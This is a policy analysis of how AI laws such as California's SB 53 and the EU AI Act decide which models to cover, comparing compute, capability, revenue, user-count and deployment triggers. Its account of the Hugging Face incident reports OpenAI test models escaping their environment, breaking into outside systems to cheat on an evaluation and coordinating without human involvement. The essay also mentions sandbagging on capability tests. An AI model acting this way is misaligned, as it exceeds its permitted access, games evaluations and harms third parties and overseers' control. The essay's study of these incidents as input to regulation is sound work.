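According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators responded to opposition by narrowing an earlier version of the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold. They also raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust part of the law by regulation.

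### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that 700 OpenAI agents were involved, which is consistent with there being two models because many agents can run on copies of the same model.

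According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI staff later said the models had used message boards to work together without human involvement.

OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This could mean that the model did not qualify as a frontier model or that the incident was not serious enough, since the law requires both for an incident to be reportable. Only the frontier-model condition depends on training compute.

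For the second, the law defines a "critical safety incident". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises the four kinds:

- a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised transfer or modification of a model's weights;
- loss of control that results in death or bodily injury;
- deceptive behaviour by a model that increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in was a loss of control, but no injuries were reported, so it does not fit the third kind. The most likely way for it to qualify was as deceptive behaviour, which requires no injury. That would require evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the deception had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

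McCandlish wrote that the state's review points to the 10^26 threshold. If that threshold did exclude the incident, OpenAI's two models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This would fit what happened in Europe, where OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office and where, Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), it was reportable under the AI Act. But the EU also has its own definition of a serious incident, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents of this type may not be reportable even in the EU.

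McCandlish's account is the most direct evidence of the state's reasoning, so the compute threshold is probably the official explanation. But the incident might not have met either condition for reporting, in which case the same break-in by a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would also have been exempt.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under another law, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. As Lecher reports, the suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. It seeks civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. The claim doesn't depend on how much compute the models took to train, but it came four months after the incident, whereas SB 53 requires a report within 15 days.

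### California's review

Two days after the attorney general sued, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

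The announcement lists three main recommendations. First, the state, rather than companies, would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Second, companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Third, the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

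None of the three specifies a number of operations, although McCandlish describes the review as pointing to the 10^26 threshold. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, covers developers at any level of training compute, but legislators would still have to decide which models need the more expensive testing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations, starting in January.

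### Why some models need less training compute

McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability. This is plausible, but "algorithms" can mean almost any improvement in how a developer builds a model, including some that depend on memory.

Even moderate improvements in methods would, within a few years, greatly reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 3.7 × 10^24 by late 2026, which is below even the EU threshold.

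A developer has to train two models that differ only in the algorithm to measure its effect. Cheng and colleagues did this for mixture-of-experts designs at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the state threshold. Anthropic could compare its old and new methods in the same way, but McCandlish didn't say in the statement how much each improvement contributed to the gain.

The available measurements give a rough idea of how much several causes can contribute:

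| Cause | Evidence | Effect, compared with more training compute | In the training total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts design | Tian and colleagues, small models | About 7-fold | Yes, but only active parameters count |
| Improvements after pre-training, including reinforcement learning | Estimates that Heim and Koessler cite | 5- to 20-fold | Training counts; better tools do not |
| Inference scaling | Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | About 10-fold, for 14 times the tokens | No |
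| Distillation | Depends on the teacher | Unknown | The teacher's training does not count |
| Longer context | *EdgeBench*, 200,000 compared with a million tokens | Unknown; 4.4 points out of 100 after 12 hours | No, apart from training on long texts |

Multiplying these factors together would be a mistake. Reinforcement learning works partly by teaching a model to use long reasoning well, so the second and third rows overlap. The figures also come from different tests and from models of very different sizes.

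DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. It has the same number of parameters as its base model, V3, so size can't explain why it reasons better. Reinforcement learning changed the values of those parameters, and R1 also writes much more reasoning before it answers. The extra reasoning would have been less useful without the reinforcement learning, and much of the benefit of the reinforcement learning would disappear if R1 had to answer immediately. No single division of the credit between the two would be correct for every task.

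Distillation is harder to assess because outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on a larger model's outputs. If Anthropic trained some of its 2026 models this way, their training compute would look low for their ability, just as it would if its algorithms had improved. The difference matters to regulators because they could question a company that distils its own model above 10^26 FLOP about the smaller models, since it is already a frontier developer, but a company that distils another firm's model may never have crossed the threshold.

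Inference scaling probably explains some of what these models achieve in practice, but not all of it, because newer models did better than older ones in AISI's tests even with the same token budgets.

The Hugging Face incident is less clear, because hundreds of agents were running at once. OpenAI has since described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. Persistence and collaboration both use a lot of inference. To measure how much they mattered, OpenAI would have to repeat the evaluation in a secure environment with fewer agents and smaller budgets.

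### How much memory explains

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, is the best candidate for a capable model that the EU threshold misses because it ignores memory. If Tian and colleagues' sevenfold saving applied at V3's scale, a dense model of the same quality would have taken about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 might then be below the threshold only because DeepSeek was willing to store 671 billion parameters. This argument depends on extrapolating from a model with 17.5 billion parameters to one almost 40 times as large.

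The same explanation is weaker for the Claude models. Anthropic has not disclosed their parameter counts, so we can't check whether the ones trained with less than 10^26 FLOP need unusually large amounts of memory. Nearly all leading models use mixtures of experts, so this design alone can't explain why newer models outperform older ones that had more training compute. The newer models might store more parameters for each one they use. If so, some of the gain that McCandlish credits to algorithms would also depend on memory.

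Better algorithms can also reduce memory needs, as DeepSeek's smaller KV caches show. So there is no general reason to expect a highly capable model trained with little compute to use a lot of memory.

The Hugging Face incident required memory, since 700 agents need somewhere to store their parameters and KV caches. But OpenAI has very large computing resources, and nothing in the accounts of the incident suggests that memory made the difference between success and failure. Memory might have limited how many agents a smaller group could run with the same models.

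The 2026 evidence therefore supports the claim that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models, but it gives much less support to the claim that ignoring memory is the reason.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal safety legislation, citing the dangers of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control.

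David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models and would therefore burden developers of less capable systems. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

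McCandlish's disclosure weakens the first part of this argument. Some models may well have taken 10^27 FLOP to train, but if others advanced the frontier with less than 10^26, the proposed threshold is within a factor of ten of the compute those models used. A threshold set just under the largest training runs would miss these smaller models.

The cost to small developers is a more serious objection. By CSIS's count, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have covered about 18 models instead of three. Not all of these come from giant companies. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100 chip, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Well-funded start-ups could afford that, but most of them could not afford the $140 million needed for 10^26. A university group or a hobbyist is unlikely to reach either threshold.

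The burden depends on the duties attached to the threshold. If California lowered only the compute threshold and kept its revenue test, a small company that crossed the new threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, but would not need a safety framework. Requiring independent testing of every model would cost much more and make Sacks's objection stronger.

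OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it lobbied against in 2025. According to Constantin, its August 2026 proposal would extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

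Neither a lower threshold nor a broader definition of an incident would necessarily have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable in California. The table assumes that OpenAI's models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that the incident did not meet the existing definition:

| Change to SB 53 | If the models took less than 10^26 FLOP | If they took more |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
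| Broaden the definition of an incident | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Do both | Reportable | Reportable |

OpenAI's request has drawn the same criticism as Anthropic's. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the executive Darren Kimura, who said that large companies may already have the resources to adjust to new rules when their competitors do not. OpenAI reports that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both companies could gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. But a lower threshold would also put more of Anthropic's models under regulation, and the evidence for lowering the threshold does not depend on the company's motives.

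The disclosure also weakens Erben and colleagues' case for raising the EU threshold to 10^26. With that threshold, the EU would have lost automatic coverage of most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced.

California's Department of Technology will have to weigh this evidence in its January 2027 recommendation on the definition of a frontier model. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the definition should reflect technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards. The EU threshold of 10^25 gives the department a precedent for a tenfold reduction, which would make up for about two years of progress at the illustrative rate of a threefold improvement each year.

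## Other triggers for regulation, and what each would catch

Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover more models, but the law would still count only training. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed several other ways to decide which models or companies a law should cover. Four questions help to compare them:

- Can the developer or a regulator know the answer before release?
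- Can outsiders check it?
- Is it hard to game, so that a developer can't escape it while keeping its model just as dangerous?
- Does it follow risk?

Much of Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as a first filter is that developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can partly check it. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare a provider's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also ask cloud companies for usage records, though about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and a developer could split a training run among several companies. It could also look for models that perform much better than their reported compute would predict, but better algorithms produce the same pattern, so this check now gives more false alarms.

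However, developers can game the total, and it is only loosely related to risk, as Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

### Training compute adjusted for inference

Regulators could keep the threshold but count more compute toward it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends converting extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the model's total.

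Pistillo and Villalobos first need a baseline for inference compute. To get the best performance from a given training budget, developers scale the number of parameters and the amount of training text together, commonly at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training then takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and use about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token at inference, which they round to 10^11.

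Under one proposal, inference at 100 to 1,000 times the normal level counts as about 100 times as much training, based on exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023. In the proposal's example, a developer runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses 10^15 FLOP of inference instead of 10^11. This raises the adjusted training total to 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The proposal describes this as a thousandfold increase in inference, but it is ten-thousandfold.

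More seriously, Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but the example's 10^11 FLOP is only enough for about one token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer uses a thousand times as much. Taken literally, their rule would multiply the training total of almost every chatbot by 100, so any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would cross the EU threshold. The rule would need a more realistic baseline, such as a 1,000-token answer.

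Even then, a developer can't know before release how much inference its users will use. A regulator could count the largest amount the developer's service allows, but a model that anyone can download has no such limit. Erben and colleagues consider downstream inference outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, so few developers may use it to avoid regulation. They also expect enforcement to be difficult for mathematics and programming, where extra inference may replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. At the upper end of that range, a model trained with 10^21 FLOP could count as reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which would make 10^21 FLOP cost about $700. No regulator could track every model trained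 for that amount.

The same approach works better for distilled models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the necessary training compute about tenfold. They would therefore lower the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. Alternatively, a law could cover every distilled model whose teacher crossed the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The developer knows before release whether a model was distilled and whether its teacher crossed the threshold, although a regulator might struggle to find an unreleased teacher.

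New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

Ord suggests a simpler way to account for inference, which is to keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A regulator would only have to check whether the developer had trained the model to reason at length, not measure how people use it. This rule would have caught DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, before its release.

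Ord acknowledges that the rule would be more complex and less clear-cut. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so in practice the rule might set a threshold of 10^24 for nearly all of them. The rule could also miss an older model that another company trains to reason, because that training can stay under the European Commission's one-third limit for modifications.

A lower threshold for reasoning models addresses a weakness of simply adding up all training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o. Compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If an operation of reasoning training adds more capability than one of pre-training,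 total compute increasingly understates what a model can do.

### Inference compute or memory at a provider

A law could instead set a threshold for the computing capacity of the companies that run models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a trigger of this kind alongside its training threshold. It covered data centres with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Caputo recommends that governments monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms, because pre-training may no longer be the main source of progress.

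Total memory bandwidth would often be a better measure of inference capacity than FLOP/s. A data centre with about 70,000 of Nvidia's H20-3e chips has as much bandwidth as one with 100,000 H100s, so it could generate about as much text when each chip serves few users. Its arithmetic speed is about 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the order's threshold. A bandwidth threshold would catch it. US export rules now consider memory bandwidth for some chips.

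Both measures describe a deployment, not a model. Suppose a translation service runs an 8-billion-parameter model and answers 100 million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each. That takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 1,000 × 10^8, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day. An attacker might use 2 × 10^19 FLOP in total on a single network, so this harmless service uses 80 times as much computation every day.

Installed capacity is fairly easy to know in advance and to check. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could find large clusters through chip sales, energy use and satellite images. But a provider could split its chips among several companies, and an attacker who rents two chips would never be noticed.

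Capacity matters more for risks that grow with the total amount of work AI does, especially automated AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing in chip-hours and publish how much goes to research and how much to serving customers. In their example of a deliberate slowdown, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. They argue that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

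Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute. Chip-hours suit this better than FLOP because they include the time chips spend waiting for memory. Reinforcement learning would therefore count more heavily than it does in a total of training FLOP.

A limit on total parameters would be closer to a limit on the memory that a model itself needs. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a draft law by Chinese scholars that would use compute, parameters or scale of use as criteria. The developer knows the number of parameters in advance, and anyone can check it if the weights are public. But a limit of 500 billion parameters would catch DeepSeek-V3 and miss Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as much compute to train. It would also encourage developers to train smaller models for longer, which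 would not necessarily make the models safer.

### Capability tests and the problem of the budget

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger directly. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" already refers to the most advanced models instead of a fixed number. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a similar US definition. That definition would be based on the capabilities that create the risks the laws address, and officials would update it regularly.

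California came close to combining capability with compute in SB 1047, a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024. An early draft would have covered a model if its training compute was large enough to suggest that it would match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The compute needed to meet that test would have fallen as algorithms improved, so the draft would probably have covered the record-setting Claude models of 2026 that took less than 10^26 FLOP.

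A law could also use an index such as Epoch AI's, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post assumes that danger doubles every five points, which would make a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, though ptd admits that this is a great simplification. Two models with the same score may differ widely in their ability to hack, so a law concerned with hacking should require a test of that ability.

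Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule triggered by test results can't require a company to protect its systems before training begins. Erben and colleagues add that scores depend on how evaluators phrase the questions, and that a failure may mean only that the evaluators didn't bring out an ability the model has. A developer can also deliberately make its model underperform (sandbagging) or submit a different version from the one it releases. Varied tests and standard procedures would reduce these problems.

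OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that is available earlier. It is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki argues that companies could compare their models this way and base shared safety standards on the results. Each company would promise not to pass a certain limit until it had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring its models.

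Pretraining loss captures algorithmic improvements that a FLOP count misses, and researchers can forecast it before training ends. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that reinforcement learning does not change it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own results and called loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A limit on pretraining loss would treat DeepSeek-R1 the same as V3, although R1 reasons much better. To measure the loss, outsiders would also need access to the base model and text that was not in its training data.

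None of these proposals settles how much inference to allow in a test. AISI's hacking results depended heavily on the token budget, so a law that applied above a certain score but didn't set a budget would let a developer avoid regulation by testing with a small one.

One possible solution, not taken from any of these proposals, is to report results at several budgets, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens per task. Suppose one model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks at the smallest budget and 22% at the largest, while another rises from 10% to 40%. A test at only the smallest budget would make the first model look more capable, even though the second would be more useful to a determined attacker. If a score was still rising at the largest budget, the developer would have to test further or assume the model could do better.

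The report would also have to state the context length, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the model found out which answers were right, since all of these affect the results. The cost should be manageable for a large developer. Runs in AISI's 50-million-token hacking tests cost about $10 on average. At that price, ten runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Larger token budgets and the specialists' time would add to that.

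### Developer size

The three US state laws already combine training compute with a revenue test. A law could instead use the developer's size as the main trigger and apply to everything a large AI developer does.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats safety frameworks and incident reports as central to these laws. Both concern a company's conduct more than any particular model. A company usually has one security team and one procedure for reporting incidents, however much compute it used to train each model. A company-wide rule would also cover models that are still in testing, such as the two that broke into Hugging Face.

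It would also avoid some difficult definitions. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. Caputo suspects that, in practice, regulators already rely on watching a few leading companies. This becomes harder if reasoning and other methods let many more companies produce advanced models.

Revenue is easy to know in advance, and auditors check it. But it is a poor measure of risk, because a start-up can train a powerful model before it earns anything, while a large retailer may train only a modest one. Spending on AI research would be a better measure because it would cover a well-funded start-up and exclude the retailer.

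Companies could still label research as product development or move it to an affiliate, so a law would need accounting rules. These might be easier to write for a whole company than for one model. Erben and colleagues object that the cost of a single model is hard to define, because it is unclear how much staff pay and spending on failed experiments to include. A company-wide total could include all such pay and spending.

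A fixed limit on a model's training cost would also correspond to more computation as chips improve. Erben and colleagues report that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold each year. On their estimate, a limit of $7 million corresponds to about 10^25 FLOP. At that rate of growth, the same limit would correspond to about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP after five years.

A law based on company size, however measured, would miss a small company that releases a powerful open-weight model. It would also miss anyone who downloads a large company's model and modifies it.

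### Reach

The EU already considers the number of users when it decides whether to designate a model. The Joint Research Centre has published a study on this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

The number of users matters most for mistakes and harmful advice. If a model gives seriously dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day will give it about 100 times a day. A more capable model that makes the same mistake in a small trial may harm nobody. The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of a model helping someone build a biological weapon, since one capable user can be enough to cause the harm.

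Before releasing a model, a developer can't know how many people will use it. Afterwards, the developer can count its registered users, but one business customer may put the model in an app with millions of users of its own. Even the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many people run it. A company could also reduce its official user count by giving customers access through a few large intermediaries. The number of users therefore works better as a reason to add duties to a service that has become popular than as the only way to find dangerous models.

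### Duties at deployment

All the triggers that apply to developers leave out a company that only runs other people's models. A law could place separate duties on such companies, and many of them already have much of the necessary technology. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models, relying mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The ratings in September 2026 were:

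| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology already in use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, filtering outputs, limiting use, suspending access |
| About two to three years away | 2 | Hardware that proves which software it ran; logs of the experts a model uses |
| About five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a provider ran a particular model; certificates for each output |
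| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request for regulatory purposes |

The fifteen methods include counting reasoning tokens and tokens retrieved from a stored KV cache. Companies collect these figures for billing, so a regulator would need no new technology to ask how much inference a customer uses. These counts come closer than any training-compute threshold to covering the resources that matter when a model runs.

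The ratings are less encouraging than they look, because a method counts as ready if a major company uses the basic technology, even if nobody has shown that it can withstand deliberate evasion. A second person independently rated the method in seven of the twenty cases. This rater agreed exactly with the first on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Their agreement score was 0.74 when weighted and 0.53 when unweighted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample.

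Ansari also considered which of four parties might try to defeat each method, at three levels of skill and resources. No method was adequate against a company that runs models with the backing of a capable state. Someone who retrains a model can remove safeguards inside it, though controls on the service around it may still work. Methods that detect unusually heavy computation will become less reliable as models need less of it. Monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems.

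The ratings apply to commercial services. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own chips has no provider to count tokens, check identity or suspend the account. If they rent chips from a cloud company, that company may know who they are but not what they are doing with the model.

These duties would complement a threshold, because a law must still specify which companies they apply to. It could require every large provider to identify its business customers and keep basic usage records, with closer checks when a customer uses an unusually large amount of inference on a potentially dangerous task. A translation service would pass such a check easily, since its computation is spread over millions of short requests.

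### What a FLOP threshold does for small developers

A developer that can't afford 10^25 FLOP of training knows before it starts that a threshold at that level won't apply, without hiring lawyers or paying for an evaluation. If a capability test were the only trigger, a three-person team might have to prove that its model was harmless. The Center for Data Innovation calls unnecessary coverage a "compliance tax", and a small team has less money to pay it.

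Some corrections that would make the training total more accurate would also weaken this protection. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six built Orca, a small model that learned from GPT-4. A lower threshold for distilled models would eventually cover teams like that one. A threshold that also depended on how customers used a model would leave the developer unsure, even after release, whether the model was covered.

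The protection also weakens as computation gets cheaper. If its price keeps falling at the rate Erben and colleagues report, training with 10^25 FLOP would cost about $1.6 million in five years instead of $7 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will have crossed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

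A government would therefore have to raise the threshold over time to keep exempting small developers, but lower it to keep covering models with a given level of capability, because better methods need less compute. EU law partly avoids this conflict by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, so it can cover the few small developers with exceptionally capable models while the rest stay exempt. The exemption saves effort but isn't evidence that a model is safe.

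### Three cases

The table compares the triggers for three illustrative models:

- **Efficient frontier model:** a large company trains it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to millions of customers.
- **Open-weight model with a large budget:** a small company trains it to reason, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Someone downloads it and spends 100 million tokens on one hacking target, using their own chips.
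- **Widely used small model:** a large company trains it with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and 100 million people use it for short translations.

The adjusted training total uses the EU threshold and treats a 1,000-token answer as normal. The entries for capability tests assume that the frontier model is dangerous at any budget and that the open-weight model is dangerous only at large budgets.

| Trigger | Efficient frontier model | Open-weight model with a large budget | Widely used small model |
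|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Not covered |
| Training compute above 10^25 | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Training compute adjusted for inference | Covered | Covered in theory, but nobody would report the inference | Not covered |
| Lower threshold of 10^24 for reasoning models | Covered | Covered before release | Not covered |
| A provider's inference compute or bandwidth | Covered | Missed | Covered, despite low risk |
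| Capability test with a small budget | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Capability tests at several budgets | Covered | Covered, if someone requires the developer to test it | Not covered |
| Company revenue or research spending | Covered | Missed | Covered, with the company's other models |
| Number of users | Covered, but only after release | Missed, unless it becomes popular | Covered |
| Duties on companies that run models | Covered | Missed | Covered |
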